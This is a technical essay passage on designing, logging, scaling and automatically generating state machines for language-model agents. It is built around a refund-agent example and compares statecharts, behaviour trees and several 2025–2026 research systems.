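After a run, developers want to know where it went wrong. A state machine can write a line to its log at every event, with the state, the event, the evidence for it and the next state. Suppose a customer complains that the agent refused a refund for a kettle that arrived last week, and the log looks like this:

| State | Event | Evidence | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
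| Identify | details given | message contains an email address | Identify |
| Identify | record found | search returned one customer | Look up order |
| Look up order | details given | message names orders 31877 and 40952; call fetches 31877 | Look up order |
| Look up order | record found | order 31877, email address matches | Check eligibility |
| Check eligibility | ineligible | bought 94 days ago, limit 30 | Close |

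The run ended in a refusal after Check eligibility, but that check worked correctly. The mistake occurred two lines higher in the log, where the model fetched order 31877 even though the customer had written that this order was fine and that the kettle in 40952 was cracked. The guard on the email address didn't catch the mistake because both orders belong to the same customer. A reader with only the state names would have suspected Check eligibility, but the evidence column lets the reader trace the refusal to the wrong order.

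The trace of a ReAct loop would contain the same message and call, but it wouldn't mark where one step of the procedure ends and the next begins, so somebody would have to work that out afterwards. The state log also makes it easy to count failures by state, which is how Wu and colleagues knew which state of their household machine to split.

If an agent runs without states, a model can read its logs and assign the stages afterward. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a model read each failed run and picked the earliest stage that the agent hadn't completed correctly. Nemotron-3 30B mostly failed to find the right file, while the 550B version usually found the right lines and then wrote a faulty fix. However, the judging model had been told which files the correct solution changes, and a shop has no such information about a live customer's request.

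People can do the same work, but slowly. For *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026), two software engineers inspected the records of 257 unsuccessful runs. They attributed 172 of the failures to too little validation, bad handling of tool failures, or errors in the state or workflow. The final verdict on a run rarely showed which of these had happened. Practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) stressed the need for traces that record state transitions along with reasoning and tool calls.

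Even a good log of failures misses runs in which nothing visibly fails. *DART* (2026), a system for recovering from tool failures, records the step, state, action and a failure signal such as a timeout or a missing input, but it explicitly excludes silent failures. In the kettle case, every call succeeded, so such a log would contain no failure.

A path through states can show where an agent got stuck without showing why. *PrefixGuard* (2026) fits state machines to recorded runs. In a phone-support case it describes, the path shows the agent looping through troubleshooting steps. Only the phone company's records show that roaming was off and that the agent never turned it on.

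### Runs that use up their retries

Thompson's experiments show that the location of a failure can be very misleading. In his design, a step is done only when its output passes a guard. If the guard rejects the output, the workflow stays at that step, and the model tries again with the error message added to its prompt. The program keeps every rejected version, so a developer can later see which step a run was in, how many attempts it made and why the guard rejected each one.

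He tested this on a two-step workflow in which the model writes tests from a task description, then writes a program that has to pass them. The guard on the first step only checks that the tests are valid Python. Three versions of the Qwen2.5-Coder model tried six tasks, with 50 trials per task. The largest succeeded in 70% of its trials overall and 98% on the easiest task, but only 14% on a password checker.

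The log records the password failures in the second step, where one program after another failed the tests. When Thompson read the rejected files, he found that the tests themselves were often wrong. Some expected error messages in the wrong order. These faulty tests had passed the first step's guard, and the second step used up its retries trying to satisfy them. His remedy is to have a person check the tests before the second step begins.

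When a step reaches its retry limit, the run fails. The log shows which step failed, but not why the guard kept rejecting the work. The model may have been too weak, or the guard may have been wrong, as with the password tests.

A machine can also escalate to a stronger remedy instead of stopping. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a strict order in which the agent may change a failed step only after using up its retries, and may ask for a new plan only after trying a changed step. A counter for each step prevents the agent from escalating too early, but code still has to start the next level when the current one runs out. If the condition for starting it never holds, runs will use up their retries and stop. A reachability check wouldn't detect this, because it can confirm that a path to the next level exists but not that a run will take it, so the condition needs its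 own test.

Agents sometimes escalate too early. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents faced a fault that lasted two tool calls. In only ten of 816 runs, they escalated when they could still have completed the repair, and nine of those ten runs came from one model.

In principle, a recorded state should also let a developer restart a failed run from where it stopped. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) found 27 public reports of people relying on this feature in agent software. It fully recovered the run in one case, partly recovered it in 13 and failed in 13. These numbers aren't a failure rate, because most of the evidence comes from bug reports, which people file when something breaks. In one typical complaint, some sessions resumed without their settings. To continue a run, the program has to restore the whole configuration, including the variables. The refund agent, for example,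 needs the order number and the count of events so far as well as the state name Get approval.

### Readable steps and unreadable decisions

A state machine's log shows the order of an agent's steps, but not the reasoning within a step. For example, the log may record that the agent left the state Check eligibility with the event *eligible*. That entry is enough for a developer to understand the decision if code made it by comparing two dates, but not if a model made it by reading the returns policy. The log should also keep any reasons the model writes down, though they may not be what actually produced the verdict.

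In the extreme case, a machine has a single working state, called Work, and one guard, "the task is done", which a model judges. With a step limit, it passes all the checks above, even though it is just a ReAct loop.

A state that covers too much also makes failures hard to trace. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts 1,586 failures by workflow stage and the ability involved, and a single combination accounts for 52.1% of them, so knowing that a failure belongs to that group doesn't narrow the search much.

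A machine can also carry out a bad procedure without error. Suppose the shop promises refunds on faulty goods for two years, but the eligibility check applies the 30-day limit for ordinary returns. The agent will refuse a refund to everyone whose kettle breaks in the second month. Every state is reachable, the steps come in the right order, and the log records a clear reason for each refusal. Someone who knows the shop's promises has to read the table and notice the mistake, but they can find the rule in one place.

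Having finitely many states doesn't make a system readable either. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) states a theorem that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, assuming the model always gives the same output for the same context. Each state is the entire content of the context window. The model's next token (a word or part of a word) depends only on that content, and adding the token produces the next state. The number of possible states is finite because there are finitely many tokens and the window has a fixed length.

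It is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000, the number of full contexts is

$$100{,}000^{200{,}000} = (10^5)^{200{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The number of possible contexts has a million and one digits. Most of these contexts are gibberish, but even the meaningful ones are far too many to list, so no program could search a graph of them state by state. If a customer writes "hello" instead of "hi", the model is in a different state, and nothing about that state shows whether the eligibility check has taken place.

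The equivalence covers only the model itself. Viriyasuthee also proves that an agent with a finite context can compute anything a Turing machine can if it can read and rewrite an unlimited external memory. No method can determine for every such system whether a run will end.

The refund machine is readable because its designer chose and named eight situations that matter for the procedure and ignored every other difference between conversations. For example, "Hello" and "hi" both leave the machine in Identify, and the table lists every event that can move it to another state.

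## How the number of transitions grows, and how to contain it

The refund agent's table fits on a page. Each new state adds a column and each new event adds a row, so adding the state Check payment and the event *not paid* raised the number of entries from 50 to 66. The number rises much faster when the machine must also track facts about the case, because every fact multiplies the number of states.

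### Entries, copies and arrows

A full table has one entry for every pair of non-final state and event, which is how five states and ten events make 50. Suppose this first version of the agent also had to know whether the customer has confirmed their identity (yes or no), which of three payment methods they used, and whether it has made zero, one, two or three retries. A plain Mealy machine can store such facts only in its state. Get approval would split into "Get approval, identity confirmed, paid by card, one retry" and 23 other copies, and so would every other state. With 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 copies of each, the five states become 120 and the 50 entries become 1,200. In general, if fact $i$ can take $v_i$ values, the table has

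$$|S| \times |X| \times v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots$$

entries, where $S$ contains only the non-final states. Ten yes-or-no facts are enough to multiply a table by 1,024.

These figures are upper limits, since some combinations may never occur. If customers must confirm their identity before the machine leaves Identify, the state already determines whether they have done so, and half of the 120 copies are unreachable.

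A diagram with $n$ states can have at most $n(n-1)$ different arrows between distinct states, which is 42 for 7 states and 2,970 for 55. This count ignores events. Most machines use far fewer arrows. The first refund machine, for example, uses 12 of its 42 possible arrows.

The number of transitions approaches its maximum when almost any state may have to follow any other. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in robots in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*. If a robot must cope with a dropped object or a blocked path at any moment, each state needs a transition to every state where work might resume. Designers can draw all those transitions, or send every failure to one selector state that inspects the situation and picks the state to resume in. With a selector, 55 working states need about 110 transitions for recovery instead of 2,970.

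In the refund agent, a selector could handle a corrected order number from any state. It would read the case record, find that the new order hasn't been looked up, and go to Look up order. But the selector needs an arrow to Refund, and every state needs an arrow to the selector, so a search with Check eligibility deleted will now find a path from Identify to Refund. The search therefore no longer proves that every payment goes through the eligibility check, which now depends on the selector's guards.

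### How many states a behaviour needs

Some of this growth is unavoidable. The essay *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* gives the exact condition. Let $f$ be a behaviour that turns each history of inputs into a history of outputs. Some Mealy machine produces $f$ if and only if

1. $f$ gives exactly one output for each input,
2. later inputs never change earlier outputs, and
3. the input histories fall into finitely many classes.

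Two histories $u$ and $v$ belong to the same class if, for every continuation $w$, the controller should produce the same outputs in response to $w$ after $u$ as after $v$.

The proof also gives the minimum number of states. If two histories lead a machine to the same state, it will respond identically from then on, so they must belong to the same class. A machine therefore needs at least one state per class. One per class is also enough. Let $[u]$ be the class of history $u$, use the classes as states, and define

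$$\delta([u], x) = [ux], \qquad \lambda([u], x) = \text{the last output in } f(ux).$$

One example in the essay is a machine that reads zeros and ones and reports at each step whether the sequence 11 has appeared so far. It needs three states: "the last symbol wasn't a 1", "the last symbol was a 1" and "11 has already occurred". A machine that outputs a 1 at every $k$-th step needs $k$ states, so a 30-step timer needs 30 states for counting alone.

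Other behaviours need infinitely many states. Suppose a machine must output 1 exactly when the number of ones it has read is a perfect square. Take two histories with $a$ and $b$ ones, where $a < b$. The gaps between squares keep growing, so we can add the same number of ones to both histories and bring the first total to a square $m^2$ whose distance to the next square is more than $b - a$. The second total then lies strictly between two squares, so the outputs differ. Histories with different totals therefore need different states, and there are infinitely many totals.

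A refund agent reaches the same limit if customers can open any number of requests and the agent may close the conversation only after settling all of them. The agent has to count the open requests, and a finite set of states cannot do that unless the number of open requests is capped.

The retry rule is a milder example of the lower bound. The agent hands a case off at the third failed search, so the machine must later treat histories with zero, one and two failures in Identify differently. Without variables, it needs three copies of Identify and three of Look up order. It must also count to 40 to enforce the cap on events. Ten states (the two sets of three and the other four) times 40 counts makes 400 combinations, of which 377 are reachable if any event can arrive at any time. The six columns of the full table represent all of these combinations.

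The same theory shows which states a designer can merge to make the machine smaller. States in the same class can be merged without changing the agent's behaviour, and some systems have a language model look for states to merge. Merging states from different classes will make the agent respond wrongly to some history.

### A repair that has to know where to return

*DatawiseAgent* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has this problem. The agent analyses data in a notebook of text and code, and has four working stages: planning, execution, debugging and filtering. An error during planning or execution sends it to debugging, where the model repairs the code, and then to filtering, where the model replaces the failed attempts with a clean version. The agent then continues with the stage that would have come next without the error.

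The right stage after filtering therefore depends on what happened before the repair, and can be planning, execution or the waiting state that ends the task. A plain deterministic machine would need separate copies of debugging and filtering for each of these three stages, which makes nine states instead of five.

You and colleagues avoid this in their main account by using a nondeterministic machine, whose transition function returns a set of possible next states. An appendix describes the deterministic version. The five-state diagram is easier to read, but it shows only where the agent might go after a repair.

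The program also keeps counters outside the five states. It allows at most 7 entries into planning, 6 into execution for each subtask and 8 debugging attempts in a row. Counting from zero, the counters can hold up to 8 × 7 × 9 = 504 combinations of values. The repair stages seem worth the extra bookkeeping. On 74 data-modelling tasks, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 98.6% with them and 87.8% without.

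### Default transitions

The refund table already uses the simplest remedy, which is to give each state a default and write rules only for the exceptions. With $n$ states and $k$ exceptions, the designer writes $n + k$ rules. The first version needed 5 + 17 = 22 rules instead of 50. In the full table, 23 of the 66 cells differ from the default, and two of those hold two rules each (retry, then hand off at the third failure), which makes 25 exceptions. With the six defaults, the total is 31 rules.

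The saving depends on $k$ staying small. An event like *person requested*, which overrides the default in every state, still takes six rules.

Defaults can also hide omissions, as with the corrected order number, and every new event adds to the risk. If the shop adds a *payment disputed* event for customers who have asked their bank to reverse the purchase, the default covers it in all six states. The agent then keeps seeking approval for a refund that the customer may also get from the bank.

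### Variables and guards

An extended state machine keeps facts in variables instead of making copies of its states to record them. In Identify, it needs two rules for failed searches. If *tool failed* arrives and the failure count is below two, the machine adds one to the count and searches again. Otherwise, it hands off. The first version of the agent could keep its five states and store the identity check, payment method and retries in three variables. DatawiseAgent needs only one variable to solve its return problem, and that variable holds the name of the next stage.

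This shortens the text but doesn't reduce what a program has to check, because five states and 24 combinations of values still make up to 120 configurations. If the transition into Refund has the guard "approved and identity confirmed", the case of a customer who reaches Get approval without confirming their identity would stay there until the cap. The arrow alone doesn't show this, so a program has to search the configurations to find it.

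A computer can easily handle 120 configurations. Adding the refund amount in cents, up to $1,000, raises the number to 12 million, and adding a variable with no upper limit makes it infinite. The program can often group values to reduce the number. If the only guard on the amount checks whether it is under $20, the program needs just two groups, which gives 240 configurations. As with the classes of histories, the program only has to distinguish values when the difference can affect a later step.

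Grouping values doesn't work when a model evaluates the guard, because nobody can list in advance which values the model will treat alike. The program then has to allow for the guard being either true or false.

### Nested states

*Statecharts* (Harel, 1987) proposed a way to draw large state machines with fewer arrows. In an ordinary diagram, a rule such as "pulling the yellow handle ejects the seat in every airborne state" needs one arrow for each airborne state. In a statechart, the designer draws a box, called a superstate, around those states, and one arrow from the edge of the box applies to all of them. In Harel's main example, a digital watch, a single arrow replaces nine.

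In the refund agent, all six non-final states can go into a superstate called Open case. One arrow from Open case to Hand off covers *person requested*, and one default covers everything that no other rule handles. Two smaller superstates inside Open case cover *tool failed* for five of the states. One contains Check eligibility, Get approval and Check payment, which all hand the case off, and the other contains Identify and Look up order, which share the retry rule. Refund keeps its own *tool failed* arrow to Check payment. This nesting reduces the 31 rules to 17.

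The smaller boxes are necessary because of a restriction in Harel's version. If a state and the box around it both have an arrow for the same event, the two contradict each other. The designer can't attach "tool failed: hand off" to Open case and then make an exception for Refund. (UML, the later standard for software diagrams, gives the inner arrow priority.)

Harel also introduced the history entry, an arrow that leads back to whichever state in a box was active last. Suppose the shop wants the agent to pause at any point, answer a question about delivery times in a separate state, and resume. Without a history entry, the machine needs six copies of the delivery state, one for each place to return to. A history entry reduces these to one, but the program has to store the last active state, so the number of configurations stays the same. A history entry wouldn't solve DatawiseAgent's problem,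 because it would return the agent to the stage where the error occurred, and the agent needs to go to the next stage.

*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies nested states to language-model agents. In this framework, a parent state's transitions also apply to its children, but there are no history entries or parallel states. Guards can test a store of earlier results or call another model. A fixed rule or a model chooses among the open transitions, unless only one is open, in which case the program takes it without calling the model.

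Chen and colleagues compared machines built in SHERPA with direct prompting on three tasks, using five models for each. The machines did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Across all five models, the average gain was 2.4 points for writing code, 6.6 for naming the classes in a software design and 1.1 for answering questions about a scene. The paper reports larger averages for code (3.25) and scene questions (2.56) because it leaves out the models that didn't improve. The small models improved on every task, and the larger versions of the same models improved in three of six comparisons.

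When writing code, a machine that kept its tests between attempts made about half as many model calls as one that wrote new tests each time. None of these experiments compared a nested machine with a flat one that behaves the same way, so they are evidence for state machines in general and not for nesting.

### Parallel states

Nesting reduces the number of arrows, but the number of states still multiplies with each independent fact the machine tracks. To avoid this, Harel split a state into components that are all active at once. The refund agent could have one component for the stage of the case (five states), one for identity (two), one for the payment method (three) and one for retries (four). The designer would then draw 5 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 14 states instead of 5 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 120. The saving grows with the size of the components. Harel points out that two components with a thousand states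 each would become a million states in a single flat machine.

The components are not fully independent. The payment may go ahead only if the identity component is in "confirmed", so the payment's guard has to refer to the identity component. If a customer writes "use my other card" while a payment is under way, the payment component switches to the new card although the money is already going to the old one. The designer has to block that change while the stage component is in Refund. The more the components refer to each other, the less a reader can learn from one of them alone. Harel acknowledges that events generated inside a statechart, simultaneous events and conditions on other components together raise very delicate problems of meaning.

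*Flattening Statecharts without Explosions* (Wasowski, 2004) presents an algorithm that removes all nesting from a statechart while keeping its parallel components. The result is at most polynomially larger than the original, which surprised people who had assumed that no such method existed. Merging the parallel components into one machine, however, causes exponential growth in the worst case. A checker that lists every combination for the refund agent still has to cover 120 configurations, even if the diagram is compact.

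### A stack

A stack lets one machine call another and resume afterwards, much as a program calls a subroutine. The program running the machines puts the return point on top of the stack and removes it when the called machine finishes. Augmented transition networks, which Harel discusses as an alternative, work this way. An arrow can be labelled with the name of another machine, which runs to its final state before the first machine continues.

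The refund agent could use a small machine for confirming identity, with states for sending a code, waiting for it and checking it. The designer writes this machine once, and the agent might call it from Identify and again if the customer changes the refund account. A stack also helps when a customer interrupts one refund to request another, because the refund machine can call itself and later return to the unfinished case. If such interruptions are unlimited, the number of configurations is infinite, and no finite-state machine can do the same job. With a single stack, a program can still work out which states are reachable, but not by listing every configuration.

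Harel objected that these networks still need a state for every combination of independent facts, and that they have no single transition out of a whole group of states. If a customer asks for a person while the identity machine is waiting for a code, that machine needs its own rule for abandoning the call, and so does every other machine the agent can call. One repair never starts another in DatawiseAgent, so it can store a single stage name instead of a full stack.

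### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree replaces transitions with a fixed priority order. Game developers introduced these trees to control characters, and roboticists later adopted them. At short intervals, the program starts at the root and works through the branches in order. Each branch returns success, failure or "running". A *sequence* node runs its children until one fails, and a *fallback* node runs them until one succeeds. The leaves are conditions to test or actions to perform.

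Designers often build a tree backwards from its goal. For the refund agent, the result would look roughly like this:

- Has the agent paid the refund for this order? If not:
  - Has the supervisor approved this order? If not:
    - Is this order eligible? If not yet known:
      - Has the agent found the order? If not, ask for the number and fetch it.
      - Run the eligibility check.
    - Send the case to the supervisor.
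  - Pay the refund.

Suppose the customer corrects the order number while the supervisor is deciding. On the next pass, the program finds that it has not fetched the current order, so it fetches it, runs the check and requests approval again. The designer doesn't have to add a transition for this case. A late approval of the old order does no harm, but only because the condition specifies "this order". If the condition were just "approved", the tree would have the same fault as the state machine.

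The tree still needs a memory, which now consists of the records its conditions read. If a condition requires a model's judgement, the program should store the result with the order number. Otherwise it will call the model again on every pass, which costs more and adds chances for error.

The order of conditions can also cause loops. Iovino and colleagues describe a robot that should pick up a cube and deliver it, with a tree that tests "at the delivery point" before "cube in hand". The robot goes to the delivery point, finds that it has no cube, sets off to fetch one, and turns back as soon as it leaves.

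Behavior trees are attractive mainly because they are easy to change. In *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2022) added a rule that a robot must recharge whenever its battery runs low. This took one new branch in the tree, but in the state machine every existing state needed a transition to the new recharging state. Inserting a branch takes a constant number of operations, while adding a state to a machine of $n$ states can involve up to $n$ transitions. This advantage depends on branches not sharing variables. The branches of a refund tree would all use the same order number, so changing how one branch sets it could break the others.

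The later comparison by the same group gives approximate formulas for the number of nodes, states and arrows that a designer has to draw. For $M$ actions, a tree has about $7M - 1$ elements. A state machine that can recover from failures has about $5M + 4 + F(M-1)$, where $F$ is the number of states connected to all others. A nested machine that imitates a tree has about $36M - 3$. For two sizes, the formulas give:

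| Design | 5 actions | 55 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | 34 | 384 |
| State machine, one fully connected state | 33 | 333 |
| State machine, all states fully connected | 49 | 3,249 |
| Nested machine imitating a tree | 177 | 1,977 |

If one state is fully connected, a machine with more than four actions is slightly smaller than the tree, but if two or more are, the tree is smaller. Hand off is the only state in the refund agent that every other state leads to, so by this rough count a tree wouldn't make the agent smaller.

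### The dispute over declarative graphs

Makers of agent software disagree about whether developers should write out such graphs. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) criticises "declarative" frameworks, in which the developer defines every branch, loop and condition in advance as a graph. The guide grants that graphs are visually clear, but argues that they soon become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic and complex, and often require a special language. OpenAI recommends its own Agents SDK, which lets developers express the logic in ordinary code without defining the whole graph first. The guide names refund approval as a task that suits an agent, because it involves judgement and exceptions.

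LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, answered point by point in *How to think about agent frameworks*. The article argues that the real choice is the one Anthropic describes, between workflows and agents, and that the difficulty has nothing to do with declarative notation. It adds that a graph can represent the Agents SDK's loop with the same flexibility. LangGraph's nodes and edges are ordinary Python or TypeScript functions, and many workflows never become so dynamic that a graph gets in the way.

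LangChain is right about the notation. A ReAct loop is a very small graph, with one node that calls the model and another that runs tools. It stays small because it leaves the order of the steps to the model. A developer who wants to fix that order still has to specify what happens when a customer corrects an order number in Get approval, whether in a transition table or an if-statement. Ordinary code offers variables and subroutines, but extended machines also have variables, and machines with a stack can handle subroutines.

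OpenAI's complaint is still reasonable for procedures with too many exceptions to list in advance, but moving those exceptions into a prompt also has limits. The same guide recommends conditional steps in the instructions for unusual cases, and suggests dividing the work among several agents once a prompt contains many if-then branches. The refund agent can combine the approaches by having a model judge difficult cases inside Check eligibility while code ensures that approval comes before payment.

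OpenAI and LangChain both sell or promote the design they recommend. OpenAI cites experience with customers and LangChain cites experience with earlier frameworks, but neither gives measurements of how much work a growing graph creates.

### What researchers have measured

The numbers of entries, copies and arrows can be calculated, but how much work they create for the people who maintain a machine is far less certain. Iovino and colleagues conclude that trees become easier to maintain than state machines as robot tasks grow more complex. They measure the number of elements in the graph, the number of operations needed for a change, and how far the changed graph differs from the original. These don't directly measure developers' effort, since a developer might make fifty identical transitions with one line of code, or spend a day on a single guard.

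They also cite two earlier comparisons, one on self-driving cars and one on a Mario game, as evidence that complexity grows linearly for trees and quadratically or worse for state machines. They consider the Mario comparison unfair because the trees and the machines were produced by different methods. Their own formula gives quadratic growth only if the number of fully connected states rises with the number of actions. With one such state, complexity grows linearly for both designs.

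Harel's evidence for statecharts is testimony from the aircraft project that engineers could find their way into any part of the description almost immediately and that reviews went quickly. Harel wrote that a serious evaluation would have to wait for good software tools.

No controlled study appears to have measured how much work it takes to maintain state machines for language-model agents as they grow. A study could ask developers to make the same change, such as handling a corrected order number, in a flat table, a nested machine, a behaviour tree and a prompt, and record how long they take and how many faults remain. It would need to include agents of several sizes, because the differences may be too small to notice with eight states.

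## Having a language model write the machine

Language models can also write state machines. The methods differ mainly in their input, which may be a short task description, a longer text such as a character profile, or a written procedure together with recorded runs. The less the input contains, the more of the procedure the model has to invent. For example, if the model is given only the fact that the agent handles refunds, it has to guess whether the shop requires a supervisor's approval.

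### From a task description

*MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) starts from a general description of a type of task, such as developing software. A designer model lists the agents the task needs, as few as possible, and gives each a prompt and tools. It then writes the states, each with an instruction, one agent to carry it out, and a list of other agents that receive the result.

The designer writes the transition conditions as sentences. For the refund agent, one might be "the customer has given a valid order number". After each output, another model call checks whether any of the current state's conditions holds. If one does, the machine moves to that condition's target state, which can be an earlier one. Otherwise the agent gets feedback and tries again in the same state. Nobody has to turn the conditions into code, but a model now judges every transition, so the risk of a wrong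 transition grows with the length of the run.

The first drafts often failed because they had too many states and passed long texts through unnecessary steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a merging step. A model compares the agents' roles in each pair of states and merges the two states if the roles are too similar to keep both. The comparison starts again after each merge, until there are no pairs left to merge.

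This test is looser than the exact one in the previous section, which allows a merge only if the machine should behave identically from both states. Check eligibility and Get approval both decide whether a customer may have a refund, so a model might well merge them and drop the supervisor from the procedure. If a procedure has mandatory steps, developers should run the reachability checks after merging.

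Merging nevertheless helped on all four kinds of task, with GPT-4o in every role:

| Version | Machine learning | Software | Creative writing | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Without merging | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Without returns to earlier states | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Without tools | not tested | not tested | 0.79 | 0.52 |
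| Best competing method | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The software score is the share of 20 checks passed across five small programs. The generated machine's programs passed 17, and those from MetaGPT, a human-designed system for software development, passed 7. The machine lost its entire lead when it couldn't return to earlier states, because a tester that found a bug couldn't send the work back to the programmer. In machine learning, a human-designed data science system did slightly better than the generated machine.

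The lead on writing and science questions probably has little to do with the state machine. The methods it was compared with there had no search engine or code interpreter, and without those tools the generated machine did no better than the best competing method.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-3.5 in one role at a time. On the five machine-learning datasets, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.46 with the weaker designer and to 0.31 with the weaker executor. (The published averages are 0.39 and 0.26, which seem to come from dividing the sum of five scores by six.) A good machine therefore didn't compensate for a weak model inside its states. Designing the machine took 5,378 tokens for software and 6,226 for machine learning, roughly an eighth of all the tokens used.

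### From a character profile

In *Codified Finite-State Machines for Role-Playing*, Peng, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the model a profile of a fictional character and have it write the transition function as code. The model first lists the character's important states, such as "alert" or "in combat". Two more are always present: "Unactivated", where the machine starts, and "Other", for anything the list doesn't cover. The model then writes the function, which takes the current state, the scene and the latest action, and returns the next state. When the next state depends on something in the story, the code sends a yes-or-no question to a smaller model.

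These questions are fixed when the code is written. In the refund agent, the code for Get approval might include the question "Does this message name a different order?" and return to Look up order if the answer is yes. A developer can read that question and test it on a hundred old messages, which is much harder when a model weighs several worded conditions at once.

Peng and colleagues first tested whether models need such code at all. They gave GPT-4.1 and its smaller version the rules of three simple machines, including one for Mario's power-ups and one for travel between the regions of *Game of Thrones*. Given a start state and up to ten actions, the models had to name the final state. Accuracy fell as the sequences got longer. Reasoning step by step helped a lot but took about 25 times as long as running the code, which was always right. This is strong evidence that code follows known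 rules better than these models do, but little evidence about whether a model extracts the right rules from a text, because the rules and actions were already clearly defined.

The second test used 5,141 scenes with 83 characters from six well-known works. The model had to predict what a character does next, and GPT-4.1 scored each prediction 100 if it matched the story, 50 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted it. The most useful baseline already turned the profile into code for choosing actions but had no state machine. Adding the machine raised the score from 81.36 to 82.65 for main characters and from 83.82 to 84.60 for minor ones. The gain is small, perhaps because GPT-4.1's training data already included these stories. Without any profile, it scored 80.39 for the main characters. With Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the machine raised the score from 60.11 to 62.77.

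Nearly all of the gain came from remembering the state. Across all characters, the score was 82.45 without a machine and 83.67 with one. When the machine returned to "Unactivated" before every step, the score fell to 82.58. Removing the "Other" state lowered the score from 83.67 to 82.92, so it helps to include a state for cases the listed ones don't cover.

A variant keeps a probability for every state instead of a single current state. If $p_i^{(t)}$ is the probability of state $i$ at step $t$, and $w_{ij}^{(t)}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ given the latest action, then

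$$p_j^{(t+1)} = \sum_i p_i^{(t)}\, w_{ij}^{(t)}.$$

The program computes the $w_{ij}$ from how strongly the small model favors "yes" on each transition's question. With Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the score slightly further, to 63.32. In a related setup, using default questions plus a few exceptions cut the number of questions from 50 to about 18 and lowered the score by 0.7 points. The variant suits a character who is half angry and half curious, but it suits a payment less well because the agent can't be partly in the Refund state.

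### From a skill document and recorded runs

Many procedures already exist as skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads when it needs them. Normally the model reads the skill and chooses every step itself. *HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) instead compiles the skill into an extended state machine and improves the machine using recorded runs.

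The machine has three kinds of working state. In a model state, the model writes something; in a judge state, it picks one label from a fixed list; and in a tool state, the program calls a tool. Each state declares which variables it reads and writes, and the model receives only those variables and the state's instruction. After each step, the program checks the state's list of transitions in order and takes the first whose guard is true. The last transition in every list is a default. If a step fails or its output is unreadable, the machine goes to a fallback state.

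The compiling model first extracts rules from the skill document, such as "get approval before paying", and must quote the passage behind each one. The program discards any rule that refers to a nonexistent tool or whose quotation doesn't appear in the document. The model then drafts a machine from the document, the rules and the tool list. If the program finds errors in the draft, it sends the model a list of them and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

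**Static checks.** Some of these are the reachability checks described earlier, including the search that deletes a required state to see whether a run could bypass it. Another check makes sure that no state reads a variable before it has a value. If $W_p$ is the set of variables that state $p$ writes, the variables certain to have a value on entering state $q$ are

$$\mathrm{Def}(q) = \bigcap_{p \to q} \big(\mathrm{Def}(p) \cup W_p\big),$$

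where the intersection covers every state $p$ with a transition to $q$. In the start state, the set contains the task's inputs and any defaults. Suppose the refund agent had a shortcut from Identify to Refund. The order number gets its value in Look up order, which the shortcut skips, so the number wouldn't be in $\mathrm{Def}(\text{Refund})$ and the check would fail.

**Aligning a trace.** The compiler now takes one recorded run at a time and goes through its tool calls and model outputs in order. For each event, the model looks for an existing state that could have done the same thing. If there is none, the compiler creates a new state, or ignores the event if it has nothing to do with the skill.

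**Adding states and transitions.** The compiler turns consecutive events in the trace into transitions. Suppose that in one run a customer corrects the order number while the case is with the supervisor, and the agent fetches the new order. The compiler matches the fetch to Look up order and adds a transition to it from Get approval, triggered by *details given*. In an older run, however, a customer in the same position only repeated an email address, and the agent replied and kept waiting. The same event now has two possible next states, so the compiler inserts a judge state, where a model decides which case applies. It also gives every new loop a counter with a limit.

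**Replay.** Finally, the program checks the changed machine again and runs it on the new trace and every trace it has accepted before. During replay, each state returns its recorded output instead of calling a model or a tool. The machine passes if it visits the matched states in the right order, avoids the fallback state and ends with the recorded outcome. If any trace fails, the compiler aligns the new trace once more. If the second attempt also fails, it discards the new trace and keeps the old machine.

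#### What replay can't guarantee

Replay protects old behaviour from new changes, which is valuable for a machine that keeps growing. But it tests only the transitions, because the model's outputs come from the recording. Replay would not reveal that the model could reason badly inside a state on the next live run.

A machine that permits too much can also pass. For example, a draft could have a transition from Look up order straight to Refund for some condition that never occurred in the recorded runs, and every old run would still replay correctly. The static checks would catch the shortcut, but only if the compiler had extracted the rule about approval.

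WorldBuilder013 and Li prove a bound on how often the machine will fail to reproduce a new trace. After $n$ accepted traces, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the failure rate is at most

$$\varepsilon_n = \frac{2|M_n|\ln(2C) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|M_n|$ is the length of the machine's description and $C$ is the size of the vocabulary it is written in. The bound gets smaller as traces accumulate, but very slowly. For a description of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, it stays above 1, and so says nothing, until the compiler has accepted more than 24,000 traces. The largest development set in the experiments had 487 tasks. The proof also assumes independent traces, whereas the compiler discards those it can't fit. In practice, the evidence that these machines work on new tasks comes from the experiments.

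#### Results

WorldBuilder013 and Li used four benchmarks: editing spreadsheets (57 test tasks), multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics (121), data analysis (51) and questions about long collections of web pages (51). Claude Fable 5.1 compiled one machine for each benchmark, using runs by qwen3.6-flash. Four models then executed these machines unchanged. The table shows the success rate in percent, first with the skill in a ReAct loop and then with the machine.

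| Benchmark | qwen3.6-flash | GLM-4.7-FlashX | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
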